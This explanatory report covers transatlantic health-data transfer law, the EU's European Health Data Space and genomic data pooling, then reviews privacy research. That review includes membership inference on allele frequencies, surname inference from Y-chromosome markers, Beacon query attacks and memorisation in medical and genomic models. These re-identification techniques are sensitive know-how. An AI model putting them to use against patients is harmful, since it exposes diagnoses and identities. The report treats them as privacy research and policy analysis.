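The third scheme, the EU–US Data Privacy Framework, dates from July 2023. The United States set up a Data Protection Review Court for it, to hear Europeans' complaints about surveillance. Philippe Latombe, a member of the French parliament, asked the EU's General Court to annul the framework, arguing that the review court is not independent and that US agencies can still collect data in bulk without prior authorisation. The General Court rejected the case on 3 September 2025 (Wery 2025, *Transfert de données personnelles vers les États-Unis*). Latombe appealed to the Court of Justice, which had not ruled by 19 November 2026 (Duball 2026, *EU, US officials unmoved by litigation potentially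 impacting Data Privacy Framework*). The framework remained in force, with more than 3,700 participating organisations.

The US Supreme Court added to the uncertainty on 29 June 2026, when its ruling in *Trump v. Slaughter* upheld the president's dismissal of an FTC commissioner without cause. EU law requires independent oversight of data protection, and the Commission's decision on the framework refers to the FTC 259 times, according to *US Supreme Court just blew up EU-US Data Transfers* by Schrems's organisation, noyb. The organisation wants the Commission to withdraw the decision. In July the European Data Protection Board asked the Commission for a review, and in August Schrems said his team was drafting a new challenge.

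Officials on both sides told a conference in November that the framework was safe. The responsible US official said that the FTC can still enforce companies' promises, and a Commission official said that the ruling mainly concerns the commercial side of the framework, not government access to data. That reasonably answers the concern about the FTC, but not noyb's other objection, that the review court exists only by an executive order that a president could change at any time. This objection may be more serious, because the lack of a judicial remedy was one of the reasons for the *Schrems II* judgment.

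The framework's collapse would not change the NIH's position, because the NIH has never been able to use it. Private universities could lose more, because a finding that US surveillance safeguards are inadequate would also cast doubt on their data-transfer contracts.

### When coded data might not count as personal

The GDPR's transfer rules apply only to personal data. If coded records did not count as personal data when the NIH held them, the agency might not need any of the transfer routes those rules provide.

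The Court of Justice ruled on coded data in September 2025 in a case about a failed Spanish bank. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), an EU agency for failing banks, had asked shareholders and creditors for comments and passed some to the consultancy Deloitte under code numbers, without the key. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees EU institutions, objected that the SRB had not told the commenters about Deloitte. In *EDPS v SRB*, the court held that coded data can be personal for the sender but not for a recipient with no realistic way to identify people. But it assessed the duty to inform people from the position of the SRB, which collected the comments and could identify who wrote them. It sent the case back to the General Court.

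The ruling helps the NIH less than it might seem to. It did not concern a transfer outside Europe, and a European institute that keeps the key linking coded data to patients still holds personal data and has duties to those patients. Genomes are also easier to trace to individuals than the comments about a bank that the case concerned.

Two months later, the Commission proposed changing the legal definition of personal data as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package that amends several EU digital laws to reduce companies' costs. *Explaining Digital Omnibus* (Rijo, 2026) puts the projected saving at €5 billion by 2029. Under the proposal, data would not necessarily count as personal just because someone could use them to identify an individual. The European regulators objected in a joint opinion, and Wojciech Wiewiórowski, who heads the EDPS, said that the change "would significantly narrow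 the concept of personal data". White reports that the member states had opposed it since February 2026 and formally agreed in October to keep the existing definition.

The European Parliament had not yet settled its own position. noyb's *Ranking* analyses more than 1,000 amendments that members of the Parliament proposed to the package's changes to the GDPR and the related rules on electronic privacy. A narrower definition could still return in the negotiations, but the member states' resistance makes that less likely. European institutes that want to send genomes to the NIH therefore cannot rely on that change.

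### How far the GDPR is to blame

The academies argue that the GDPR leaves no workable way to share health data with public research bodies in countries without an adequacy decision. Research Professional News' *GDPR still causing many challenges for global research* (2024) later reported that Science Europe, an association of major research funders and institutions, considered the law a hindrance to international research six years after it took effect.

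Others think this goes too far. Hallinan and colleagues, who are critical of the situation after *Schrems II*, write that the law had "generally functioned" for sending health data abroad before that ruling, with some exceptions. A 2019 study by the European Parliament's research service found that the GDPR's likely effect on transfers outside Europe was neither positive nor negative. The academies reject that conclusion because of the cases they collected. Institutions may also be responsible for some of the obstruction. *Rewriting the data rule book* (2020) cites experts who say that data holders sometimes use the GDPR as "an excuse" for not sharing, even where the public interest is clear. Their caution is understandable, since a mistake can bring a heavy fine and refusing to share does them little harm.

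The evidence supports a narrower complaint than the academies make in their broadest statements. The GDPR blocks routine transfers of health data to US federal agencies, although the Finnish agreement shows that a willing partner can sometimes arrange a transfer. It does not block health research with the United States in general, because private institutions can sign the standard clauses.

US law causes much of the problem. US statutes and sovereign immunity prevent the NIH from signing the standard clauses, and US surveillance powers led the court to strike down two arrangements. The academies concede that the EU cannot solve the surveillance problem alone. But the Commission could have written clauses that a government agency can accept. Its November 2020 draft of new standard clauses clarified some points about archiving laws but did not resolve the terms on redress and compensation.

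Most of the proposed remedies would replace those terms. The academies want a version of the standard clauses for scientific research. They also suggest that the European Health Data Space, then a plan for reusing health records within the EU, should take account of sharing with researchers outside the EU. Hallinan and colleagues favour international agreements limited to health research. According to *GDPR and clinical research*, a commentary by the law firm Ropes & Gray, Eiss later called in the *Financial Times* for a pact that builds on the Data Privacy Framework.

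A simple exemption for research would be easier to write, but the field might lose some of its volunteers. A review of earlier studies found wide public support for sharing health data, provided researchers keep the data confidential. A survey in 22 countries found relatively little willingness to donate data, particularly if many users would have access.

The "Umbrella Agreement" of 2017, which protects personal data that European and US authorities exchange in criminal cases, is a precedent for an agreement between governments. Eiss cites it as evidence that the two legal systems share enough principles for a similar deal on biomedical research, but accepts that the United States may first have to change its law to give Europeans a right to redress. The United States has since limited the transfer of its own data to countries of concern, but those limits do not provide that right.

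## The European Health Data Space and the shared European genome network

The European Health Data Space (EHDS), still a plan when the European academies wrote their report, became law in February 2025 as *Regulation (EU) 2025/327 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025). Besides giving patients and doctors better access to medical records across the EU, the law governs "secondary use", the reuse of health data for research, policy and similar purposes. It requires institutions that hold health data to supply them when a public authority asks, whereas the Pan-Cancer project and the NIH's collaborations depended on institutions that chose to share. The main obligations start in 2029, so nobody knows yet how well compulsory pooling will work.

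### Who must supply data, and on what terms

The duty covers 17 categories of data, including patient records, insurance claims, disease registries, biobanks, genomes and data from wellness apps. It binds companies as well as public hospitals, but exempts individual researchers and the smallest firms unless a member state decides otherwise. A company can't refuse just because its data contain trade secrets. If a holder obstructs a request or misses the deadline, the authority can fine it for each day of delay.

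Under the European Health Data Space, each member state must have at least one health data access body. This authority decides on applications, collects the data from the holders and gives the researcher access. It provides anonymous data if that is enough for the project. Otherwise it provides pseudonymised data, and the access body or a trusted third party keeps the key that links the data to individuals.

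A successful applicant receives a permit that names the purpose and the people who may see the data. Users must work in a "secure processing environment", the EU's term for the kind of system used in data visiting. The access body must inspect files before anyone downloads them, and no personal data may leave the environment. UK Biobank had no comparable output check before the sale listings of 2026.

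Researchers and companies may not use the data to make decisions about someone's job offer, insurance or credit, to advertise, or to develop harmful products such as tobacco or weapons. The regulation gives the police no new access to the records. Anyone who uses the data for a banned purpose, tries to re-identify someone or takes personal data out of the environment can be fined up to €20 million or, for a company, up to 4% of worldwide annual turnover if that is higher.

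Patients do not have to consent, but they can opt out at any time without giving a reason. This avoids the reliance on old consent forms that helped split the Pan-Cancer data. But a permit issued before someone opts out still covers that person's data, and permits can last ten years, with one extension of up to ten more. A data holder that can no longer tell which record belongs to whom also does not have to collect new information to identify someone who opts out.

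### One request for records from three countries

Suppose a Belgian university wants coded hospital records of children with a rare cancer from Spain, Denmark and Poland. It submits one application to the Belgian access body, to the access body in one of those three countries, or through HealthData@EU, the network that will connect the national systems. The application then goes automatically to the authorities in all three countries.

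Each authority decides for itself. It may consider the others' decisions or recognise their permits, but the regulation does not require it to. Denmark's authority could therefore refuse a project that Spain's and Poland's had approved. Before issuing a permit, each authority must also consider risks to national security and tell the university what the data will cost.

If the complete application arrives on 1 April 2030, the access bodies have three months, until 1 July, to decide. They then request the records from the hospitals, which have another three months, until 1 October, to provide them. The access bodies then have two months, until 1 December, to prepare the data and give the researchers access, so the whole process takes up to eight months.

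An access body can extend the deadline for its own decision by three months and the hospitals' deadline by another three. With both extensions, the researchers would start on 1 June 2031, 14 months after applying. They could wait even longer, because an access body can set itself a longer period for the final step. The regulation lets access bodies fine hospitals for delays but sets no similar fine for their own, requiring them only to report their average times.

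Some large holders can qualify as "trusted" holders, which allows a simplified procedure. The trusted holder assesses the application within two months, and the access body then has two months to decide. The total of four months is one month longer than the ordinary limit, so the procedure is more likely to reduce the access body's work than the applicant's wait.

Eight months is longer than the four to six months the Netherlands Cancer Institute takes for one dataset. It compares better when the data come from several countries, since the READISCA ataxia project lost almost two years to negotiations. The improvement depends on all three authorities meeting their deadlines, because the slowest determines how long the process takes.

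The approved records may still be in three separate environments, which would prevent the Belgian team from merging them. The European Commission can provide a common environment for all the data if at least two countries ask, but it does not have to. Each authority also decides whether to put its data there. For a rare cancer, this decision could matter more than the waiting time.

The team must publish its results within 18 months of finishing, and the published results may contain only anonymous data. The access bodies delete the records within six months after the permit expires.

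### When the rules start to apply

The law takes effect in stages over ten years.

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 25 March 2025 | The regulation entered into force |
| 26 March 2027 | General start date; member states must have named their access bodies, and the Commission must have issued the technical rules |
| 26 March 2029 | Rules on reuse begin for most data, including patient records, registries and insurance claims |
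| 26 March 2031 | Rules on reuse extend to genomes and other molecular data, clinical trials, research cohorts, and social and environmental factors |
| 26 March 2035 | Countries outside the EU can join HealthData@EU |

Data from biobanks are due in 2029, but the genomes in those biobanks are presumably not due until 2031. Even then, member states may impose stricter conditions on genomic and biobank data. Differences between national rules for these categories already caused ICGC-ARGO the most difficulty, so the law may help genomics least, although it is the field with the most experience of pooling data.

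### What countries outside the EU can get

Researchers based outside the EU can apply only if their country gives Europeans similar access to its own health data. The regulation offers two ways to meet this condition. From 2035, a country can join HealthData@EU if it follows the same rules and the Commission has checked its systems, including its secure environments. Or the Commission can find that a country already lets EU applicants use its data on terms no more restrictive than the EU's own. The 2035 date does not apply to this second route, so that country's researchers could in principle apply once the reuse rules begin in 2029. The Commission must withdraw its approval if the country stops meeting the condition.

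Neither route replaces the GDPR's transfer rules, and member states may add further limits. Access bodies must store and process personal health data inside the EU or in a country with an adequacy decision. The regulation's binding article imposes this requirement on all member states, although the preamble describes it as optional for them. Even anonymised data can face extra restrictions on leaving the EU if they concern very few people, as with a rare disease.

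The UK is fairly well placed to take part in the EHDS. The Commission has treated British data protection as adequate since 2021, and British institutions such as Genomics England already run secure environments. The remaining condition is reciprocity, so the UK would have to open its health data to applicants from the whole EU on comparable terms. The government had no clear position on the EHDS by mid-2026, according to Understanding Patient Data (2026), a British organisation that works on public trust in the use of health data. The experts it consulted saw a risk that British and European rules would diverge and hamper joint research. They also expected European standards to influence British research whether or not the UK takes part.

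Much will depend on how the access bodies interpret the conditions. TEHDAS2, a joint project of the 27 member states, Norway and Iceland, advises them on this. It began in May 2024 and was due to end in December 2026. Its *Guideline for Health Data Access Bodies on international and third country access* (2026) was still a draft when the public consultation closed in June. The guidelines will not be legally binding, according to MedTech Europe (2026), the trade association of the medical technology industry.

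The United States faces greater difficulty. Its patient records are scattered among private hospitals, insurers and public programmes, and no national authority can open them all to Europeans. It is unclear whether the Commission would accept access to a few large federal databases as enough. Even if it did, the NIH could not sign the standard contractual clauses. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, hoped in an article written during the EHDS consultation that the plan would help repair transatlantic data sharing, but the final law leaves the legal obstacle unchanged.

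American researchers still have some options. A European partner can apply for the data and share the anonymous results. A US company with a European subsidiary could presumably apply through it, which would again favour companies over the NIH. The regulation also does not affect contracts and administrative arrangements between institutions, so a European institute can still agree to share data directly if the GDPR allows the transfer.

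Reciprocity is attractive for allies considering similar schemes because each partner has to contribute data to gain access. But it works best between countries whose governments control similar resources. A country whose most valuable data belong to private companies may be unable to offer the same terms, even if its government wants to.

### The 1+ Million Genomes initiative

Long before the regulation, European governments tried to pool genomes by voluntary agreement. According to the European Commission, 25 EU countries, the UK and Norway signed a declaration on building shared infrastructure for genomic data on 10 April 2018. The 1+ Million Genomes initiative aimed to make at least one million genomes accessible across borders by 2022.

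It missed that date. The main project to build the network, the Genomic Data Infrastructure (GDI), began only in November 2022 and was due to run until October 2026, according to *European Genomic Data Infrastructure*, a page from Sciensano, Belgium's public health institute. Cyprus, Hungary, Malta and Romania joined later, and the Commission expected them to be fully integrated by 2026.

The GDI is federated, so genomes stay in national databases under national control. The network connects these databases so that approved researchers can find and analyse genomes and linked clinical information across borders. GDI (2023) listed a platform for distributed analysis, similar in principle to OHDSI's, among the project's intended outcomes. CNAG, a Spanish genome centre, said the partners planned to test the system on synthetic data before opening it to real genomes. This lets engineers find faults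 without risking patients' data, but it also means that a working network does not show that researchers can access real genomes.

Federation is particularly weak for studying rare diseases. Suppose three countries each have four patients with the same rare variant, and each hides counts below five, as Genomics England does. A researcher who queries all three receives "<5" three times and can't tell whether there are three patients or twelve. If the countries merged the records in one secure environment, the total of twelve would be large enough to release. Federated systems can avoid this problem by securely combining the counts before anyone sees them, but every country then has to accept the same method.

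By 2026 the partners had built technical systems and agreed on policies that other projects could use. These were the main subject of a January 2026 meeting, described in GDI and B1MGplus' *GDI/B1MGplus Stakeholder Forum 2025* (2026). It is unclear how many genomes a researcher can reach through the network, and there is no good evidence that the number is near one million. The UK's role has also become less certain. INAB|CERTH's *Beyond 1 Million Genomes plus*, a page on the project that now coordinates the initiative, describes the initiative as a commitment of 25 EU countries and Norway.

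The United States has taken a more centralised approach. In mid-2026, the NIH's All of Us programme released data linking 535,000 genomes to medical records, according to The Next Web's *NIH unveils the world's largest genomics-and-health database* (2026). A single programme with one set of rules avoids most of the negotiation that slowed the Europeans. But it also depends on one funder, and the programme's budget fell by 72% around the time of the release. A European network would probably survive if one country stopped funding it.

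### Readiness, cost and differing opt-outs

Member states are preparing for 2029 at different speeds. Finland already has a permit authority, Findata, and one of its specialists led the writing of TEHDAS2's guidance on handling applications. Spain opened a national portal in February 2026 and had listed more than 330 datasets by August, according to the Spanish government's open data site (datos.gob.es, 2026). Listing a dataset is easier than preparing it to be combined with another country's, which may take months of cleaning and conversion.

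TEHDAS2 (2026) reports that participants at a May 2026 workshop called for shared secure environments and better tools for federated analysis. The Belgian team in the example would need both to study three countries' records together. In June, the Commission met companies, researchers, hospitals and patient groups to discuss how to implement the law. The European Commission's *Implementation dialogue on the European Health Data Space Regulation* (2026) lists "the potential for simplification" on the meeting's agenda, nine months before the law's general start date.

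According to the regulation's preamble, supplying data will need extra resources, especially in public healthcare, and the EU and its members still have to find a fair way to divide the cost. Access bodies can charge applicants for processing their requests and for the data holders' work in preparing the data. Member states can offer discounts to university researchers but are not required to. Fees from three countries could deter a small research group even if all three approve its project.

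The opt-out caused the sharpest political dispute. It derailed what negotiators had expected to be their final talks in March 2024, according to Pink Sheet's *European Health Data Space Talks Falter Over Opt-Out Issue*. Two days later they reached a deal that included the right to opt out, with some limits, according to Citeline's *EU Reaches Last-Minute Agreement On Health Data Space After Tough Negotiations*.

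Under this compromise, a member state may let public bodies, and others working for them, use the data of people who have opted out. The purpose must be public health, policy, official statistics or research of important public interest, and the body must have no other timely way to get the data. Countries that adopt the exception will supply fuller datasets for such projects than those that don't. If people who opt out are healthier or sicker than average, an apparent difference between two countries could come from their opt-out rules. Researchers will need to know how many records are missing in each country, and preferably something about the people who opted out.

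Inoue and Viberg Johansson (2026), in *Ethics of Health Data Infrastructures*, use the UK Biobank listings to argue that the EHDS also needs continuing oversight of what happens to data after approval. The regulation partly provides this through access logs, audits, fines and exclusions of up to five years. These measures should work reasonably well against a European university but may have less effect on a user outside the EU, where an access body would struggle to collect a fine.

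### Training AI models on the data

The regulation explicitly permits training, testing and evaluating algorithms, including AI systems, and companies can apply as well as universities. The work must be health-related research that contributes to public health or to the quality and safety of care, and it must aim to benefit patients, doctors or others who use the results. Training a model to detect tumours in scans clearly qualifies, but a developer that wanted millions of patient records to improve a general-purpose chatbot would have a much weaker case.

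A developer who has permission to train a model in the secure environment may not be allowed to take it out. Only non-personal data may leave, and a trained model can sometimes reproduce parts of the records it learned from. An access body would therefore have to judge whether the model weights contain personal data, which is far harder than checking a table for small counts. If it approves a model that does, patient data could leave undetected in the weights, but if it is too cautious, developers will be able to train models but not use them. Applicants also have to specify the computing resources they need, and a national health authority may not have enough chips to train a large model.

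Timing is another difficulty. HealthAI's *Turning the EU AI Act into action for health across Europe* (2026) draws on 20 consultations and a study of policy in Germany, France, Italy and Spain, and concludes that the infrastructure AI developers need, including harmonised health data, is arriving later than the legal duties it is supposed to help them meet. Developers who need European genomes will wait longest, because the duty to supply genomic data begins only in 2031.

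## What published statistics and trained models reveal about the people in the data

In 2008, geneticists learned that averages over hundreds of people do not always hide the individuals in them. Until then, the NIH and many research groups had openly published how common each genetic variant was among a study's participants, because they assumed that these averages hid everyone. A European access body that has to decide whether a trained model contains personal data will face a harder version of this problem.

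### Finding one person in a pool of DNA

Homer, Szelinger and colleagues (2008), in *Resolving Individuals Contributing Trace Amounts of DNA to Highly Complex Mixtures*, were working on a forensic question: is a suspect's DNA present in a sample that many people have left traces in? Their test needs the suspect's own genotype, the variant frequencies in the mixture, and the frequencies in a reference population of similar ancestry. At each position where people commonly differ by one letter, the test computes

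*D* = |*Y* − *P*| − |*Y* − *M*|

Here *Y* is the variant's frequency in the suspect (0, 0.5 or 1, for zero, one or two copies), *P* is its frequency in the reference population, and *M* is its frequency in the mixture. *D* is positive if the suspect is closer to the mixture than to the reference population.

Suppose a variant has a frequency of 50% in the population and 52% in the mixture. *D* is then 0.50 − 0.48 = +0.02 for a suspect with two copies and −0.02 for a suspect with none. A single result tells us little, because the mixture could differ from the population by chance. But over hundreds of thousands of variants, the chance differences largely cancel out, while a contributor's own DNA consistently shifts the mixture slightly towards them. The test therefore averages *D* over all the variants and divides the average by its standard error.

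Homer and colleagues mixed DNA from known volunteers and measured about 500,000 variants. In every mixture of more than 40 people, they detected all the contributors they tested for, with no false positives, even when each person had supplied around 0.2% of the DNA. They could distinguish contributors from non-contributors equally well with 50,000 variants. In mixtures of two people, the test also flagged the contributors' parents and children, so a relative's genotype can be enough to detect someone's DNA in a mixture.

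The same arithmetic works on a published table of frequencies. This was an early form of membership inference, or testing whether a given person's data were used in a published statistic or a trained model. The attacker must already have the target's genotype and learns only that the person took part in the study. If the study recruited people with schizophrenia, that amounts to a diagnosis. The NIH moved its summary results to controlled access the same year, and the Wellcome Trust, a large British research funder, also tightened its rules.

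### Why large studies hide people better

A year later, Sankararaman, Obozinski and colleagues (2009), in *Genomic privacy and limits of individual detection in a pool*, set out to tell researchers how many variants they could publish safely. Murakonda, Shokri and Theodorakopoulos (2019), in *Quantifying the Privacy Risks of Learning High-Dimensional Graphical Models*, restate their rule. If a study publishes the frequencies of *m* independent variants among *n* people, the best possible test satisfies

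*z*(1 − *α*) + *z*(*β*) ≈ √(*m*/*n*)

In this equation, *α* is the share of outsiders the test wrongly flags, *β* is the share of participants it correctly detects, and *z* converts a proportion into standard deviations on the normal curve. The right-hand side is the gap between the average scores of participants and outsiders, in standard deviations.

With 100,000 variants and 1,000 people, the result is √(100,000/1,000) = 10. The two groups then barely overlap, and an attacker could detect nearly every participant while wrongly flagging fewer than one outsider in a million. With 1,000 variants and 1,000 people, the result is 1. An attacker who accepts wrongly flagging 5% of outsiders would then detect about 26% of participants. An employer who tested 1,000 staff, two of whom had taken part, would wrongly flag about 50 of them and probably find at most one participant.

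The table applies the rule to several cases at a false-alarm rate of 5%. Random guessing at that rate would also "detect" 5% of participants.

| Independent variants | People in the study | √(*m*/*n*) | Participants detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 1,000 | 10 | almost 100% |
| 50,000 | 1,000 | 7.1 | almost 100% |
| 50,000 | 10,000 | 2.2 | 72% |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 1 | 26% |
| 50,000 | 500,000 | 0.3 | 9% |

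Pooling therefore helps protect participants and also increases a study's statistical power. Participants are far more exposed when ten partners each publish frequencies for 1,000 people than when the partners publish a single table for all 10,000. The partners lose this protection if they also publish the figures for each country.

The rule assumes ideal conditions for an attacker: the variants are independent, none is extremely rare, and the attacker knows the exact frequencies in the population from which the participants came. Neighbouring variants are usually inherited together, so a human genome contains fewer independent ones than a laboratory can measure. Visscher and Hill (2009), in *The Limits of Individual Identification from Sample Allele Frequencies*, put the number at around 50,000, which makes the example with 100,000 unrealistic. In their simulations with 50,000 variants and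 10,000 participants, the test detected 71% of participants when the attacker knew the population frequencies exactly, but only 19% when the attacker had to estimate them from 1,000 other people.

A poor reference sample can also produce false positives. When Visscher and Hill simulated a study of 1,000 people and a reference sample of 100, Homer's original test wrongly flagged 99% of people outside the study as participants. Their own version of the test kept the rate near 6%. Braun, Rowe and colleagues (2009), in *Needles in the Haystack*, also found it difficult to set a reliable threshold for the original test.

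Recent results on real genotypes fall well below the theoretical limit. Ghasemian, Gerido and Ayday (2026), in *Quantifying Membership Inference Risks in Genomic Data Sharing*, tested a group of 100 people at a 5% false-alarm rate and detected about 39% of them with 1,000 variants and 59% with 5,000. The limits under the rule are about 94% and almost 100%. Correlated variants and imperfect reference data probably explain much of the gap. The rule is useful for warning about the worst case, but a data holder who relied on it alone would withhold more data than necessary.

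### Surnames and yes-or-no queries

Membership inference requires the target's genotype. In 2013, Gymrek and colleagues showed how an attacker could instead start with an unnamed genome and try to identify the person it came from. In many societies, a father passes both his surname and his Y chromosome to his sons. Amateur genealogists post surnames online with short repeated patterns from their Y chromosomes, so an attacker can extract the same patterns from a "de-identified" genome and search for a likely surname. That surname, together with an age and a US state, may leave very few candidates.

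According to *Aftermath of bustamante attack on genomic beacon service*, an attacker could infer the surnames of 10 to 14% of white men in the United States by searching the two largest genealogy sites of this kind. The method doesn't work directly on women, who have no Y chromosome, and adoption or a change of name can lead to the wrong family. Fierce Healthcare's *Patients can be ID'd in 'anonymous' public genetics databases* reports that the NIH responded by removing participants' ages from public view. This took away one of the clues needed to identify a person from a surname, but did not change the genomes or the genealogy sites.

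Larger genealogy databases have since made surnames less important. Later work by Erlich, one of Gymrek's co-authors, found that a database covering about 2% of a population is enough to trace nearly anyone in that population through a third cousin or closer relative. This is hard to prevent because people can upload their own DNA without permission from the relatives they expose. Outside information is also central to the 2026 dispute over re-identifying UK Biobank participants.

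The third attack used a Beacon, a service designed to reveal as little as possible. Fiume, Cupak and colleagues (2019) describe the system in *Federated discovery and sharing of genomic data using Beacons*. A user asks whether anyone in a collection of genomes carries a particular variant, and the Beacon answers only yes or no. A doctor who finds a rare variant in a patient can use Beacons to find out which institutions have seen it before.

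In 2015, Shringarpure and Bustamante showed that enough yes-or-no answers from a Beacon about which variants its collection contains can reveal whether a particular person is in it. *Defending Against Membership Inference Attacks on Beacon Services* (2021) explains that the chance that none of *n* people carries a variant with frequency *f* is (1 − *f*)²ⁿ, because each person has two copies of the genome. For a variant with a frequency of 1 in 10,000 and a Beacon with 1,000 people, that chance is about 82%, so the Beacon has an 18% chance of answering "yes" even if the target isn't in it. If the target carries ten such variants, the chance that the Beacon would answer "yes" to all ten without the target is 0.18¹⁰, or less than one in 20 million. A real attack needs more queries, because the attacker must allow for sequencing errors and may not know which variants are rare. Shringarpure and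 Bustamante needed about 5,000 queries for a simulated Beacon of 1,000 people and 250 for a real one of 65.

An outsider learns little from the attack if the Beacon covers a general population, but much more if everyone in it has the same disease. Operators can merge several collections behind one Beacon, so that a "yes" does not point to a particular study, and the Beacon standard lets them reserve some answers for registered or approved users. Researchers have also proposed capping the number of queries, adding occasional false answers, and answering "no" when only one person carries the variant. The last defence removes the most revealing answers, which are also the ones doctors most need. *Beacon Reconstruction Attack*, published in 2025, describes how an attacker can partly rebuild genomes from a Beacon's summary statistics and then use them for membership inference.

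### Why the NIH reopened most summary results

On 1 November 2018, the NIH reopened public access to the summary results of most studies it supports, ten years after closing it. *Protecting Participants, Empowering Researchers* (Green, 2018), by the director of the agency's genome institute, explains why. Journals and other public databases had continued to publish such results throughout the decade. The NIH knew of no one who had used them to match a person to a study, except researchers proving that it was possible. Through consultations, it also found that access had large benefits for research and medical care, such as letting a laboratory check whether a variant in a sick child is common among healthy people.

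The NIH kept controls for studies with particular risks, such as those of isolated communities or of people with rare or stigmatised conditions. The institution that submits the data decides whether a study is "sensitive", according to UC Irvine's *An update to the NIH Policy for the Management of Genomics Summary* (2018). Researchers who want a sensitive study's summary results must apply for access to the full dataset.

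The lack of known cases is weaker evidence than it seems, because an insurer or government that identified someone this way would have no reason to announce it. The theory supports the decision better. Studies had grown since 2008, and Bacanu argued in *Sharing extended summary data from contemporary genetics studies is unlikely to threaten* (2017) that data from modern studies posed little danger to participants' privacy. The exceptions also fit the theory, since studies of rare conditions and isolated groups are usually small. The NIH still held its position in 2025, when it proposed controlled access for most individual genomic data but named summary results as data that typically should not need it (NIH, 2025).

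### What medical and genomic models memorise

A table of frequencies is a simple model with one number for each variant. Murakonda and colleagues extended the detection rule to Bayesian networks, which use explicit probabilities to describe how variables depend on one another. In the rule, they replaced the number of variants with the number of independent parameters. Quadrupling the number of parameters doubles the separation between participants and outsiders, while quadrupling the number of people in the data halves it.

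There is no equally reliable rule for neural networks, so researchers have to attack them to find out what they reveal. Besides membership inference, they test for memorisation, in which a model stores details of individual records as well as general patterns. Memorisation is hard to identify in medicine, because a model that completes a patient's record correctly may have memorised it or may have inferred the missing details from general patterns, as a competent doctor could.

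In *An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models*, Tonekaboni, Fallahpour and colleagues (2025) studied a model trained on MIMIC-IV, a widely used collection of coded US hospital records. They gave the model part of a training patient's record, removed every entry directly related to a sensitive diagnosis, and had it generate the rest many times. Given only basic details such as age and sex, the model did not produce the diagnosis in more than 30% of its attempts for any patient. Given the first 50 entries, it exceeded 30% for a mental health condition in 202 cases, and 72% of those predictions were correct.

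Some of this was ordinary medical inference, such as predicting HIV for a patient with a very low count of a certain immune cell. The model also predicted alcohol abuse for a 48-year-old when the prompt said little about the patient beyond a history of falls. That looks more like memorisation, but a doctor might also suspect alcohol, so the test can't show whether the model memorised this or inferred it.

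Stibbe, Placidi and colleagues (2026), in *Constructing and Validating Memorisation Audits for EHR Foundation Models*, trained a model on 228,508 MIMIC-IV patients and ran the same attacks on those patients and on patients whose records it had never seen. Given a short opening that matched only one training patient, the best version generated a depression diagnosis in 16.4% of attempts for training patients with depression and in 16.8% for unseen patients with the same diagnosis. When the model had to continue a longer record, its accuracy was at most 0.7 percentage points higher for training patients than for unseen ones.

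For a more sensitive test, they added a random label, A or B, to the end of every record and trained a second model. Medical knowledge cannot help predict a random label, so doing better than chance must come from memory. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the model scored 0.549 for training patients and 0.500 for the others. A model they deliberately overtrained on 1,000 patients scored 1.000. The larger model had 49.5 million parameters, for which the Bayesian-network rule would give a separation of almost 15 and predict near-certain detection. These tests found nothing close to that, though a different attack might do better, and a few patients could be badly exposed even if the average is low.

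The results for genomic models are less reassuring. Nemecek, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Memorization and Privacy Risks in Genomic Language Models*, planted random 64-letter DNA sequences in small training sets and fine-tuned four models on them. They gave each model the beginning of a planted sequence and tried to recover the rest. With Evo, the largest model at 7 billion parameters, they recovered every sequence planted in real DNA, including those that appeared only once. With DNABERT-2, they recovered about 12 to 15%. With a small model built for the study, they recovered around 10% of sequences that appeared once and 88 to 100% of those that appeared 20 times.

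Membership inference worked moderately well on all four models, scoring between 0.70 and 0.79 on the same scale. DNABERT-2 resisted extraction but was still clearly more confident about the planted sequences than about new ones, so a model that passes one privacy test may fail another.

Nemecek and colleagues chose conditions that favour memorisation. Each training set had only 1,000 sequences of 256 letters, and the DNA came from bacteria, yeast and a multi-species benchmark, not from identifiable patients. Their attacker also knew how each sequence began. *Clinically Grounded Privacy Evaluation of Medical LMs* (2026) similarly criticises earlier tests on medical text, many of which assume that the attacker already has part of the patient's notes. But small training sets are normal in rare disease research, where a hospital may adapt a large general model to a few hundred patients. Such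 a project probably carries a much higher risk per patient than a model trained on a whole health system. Federated learning does not avoid the problem, because the finished model can still memorise records and the updates that sites exchange can also leak information.

### Whether model weights count as data

The NIH took a cautious position on 28 March 2025 in its notice NOT-OD-25-081, *Protecting Human Genomic Data when Developing Generative Artificial Intelligence Tools and Applications*, which covers generative models trained on human genomic data from its controlled-access databases. The notice classes these models, including their parameters, as "Data Derivatives", which puts them under the same contract as the data. Researchers may train a generative model if the NIH has approved that use, but they may share it only with collaborators who are also approved users of the data. They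 must delete the model when the project closes, though they can apply to renew the project. They may not paste controlled data into public AI tools.

In an international consortium, therefore, every partner who receives the model needs NIH approval, and nobody can publish the weights. Two months later, in *Request for Information on Responsibly Developing and Sharing Generative Artificial Intelligence Tools* (2025), NIH called the restriction a temporary pause and asked how developers could prevent leaks. It promised further guidance but does not appear to have issued any that replaces the notice.

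The main argument for treating weights as data is that the NIH could not recall a released model if someone found a better way to extract its training data five years later. Nobody can inspect weights and list the records they contain, and the results for Evo show that a large model can store a sequence that appears only once in its training data. Participants also agreed to controlled access, and a model that reproduces their data would let others bypass those controls.

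However, the notice applies the same rule to every generative model, whether it was trained on data from 200 patients or 200,000, although the evidence suggests that the risks differ greatly. The NIH accepts a small risk from summary results because they are so useful, and some models may leak less than a table of frequencies from a small study. Deleting a model at the end of a project also makes it harder for other scientists to check the published findings. The American Medical Informatics Association (AMIA, 2026) urged the NIH to explicitly support reproducible AI development inside controlled-access environments.

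Some options fall between a ban and open release. Differential privacy adds random noise during training so that the finished model would be almost the same with or without any one person's data. Nemecek and colleagues point out that, unlike other common precautions, it offers a formal guarantee, but that it makes models less accurate. The guarantee is also weaker for genomes, because relatives in the same dataset share DNA. *Generating synthetic genotypes using diffusion models* proposes keeping the model private and publishing only artificial genomes that it generates. This makes attacks harder but offers no mathematical guarantee.

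The NIH could also decide case by case whether to release a model's weights, as it does for summary results. A developer would plant random labels in the training data, as Stibbe and colleagues did, run several different attacks, and submit the results with the release request. Models trained on small or sensitive groups would stay under controlled access. A blanket rule makes sense while such tests are new, but it will be harder to defend as a permanent policy if models trained on large populations keep passing the tests.

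## Training one model across many hospitals and companies without moving the data

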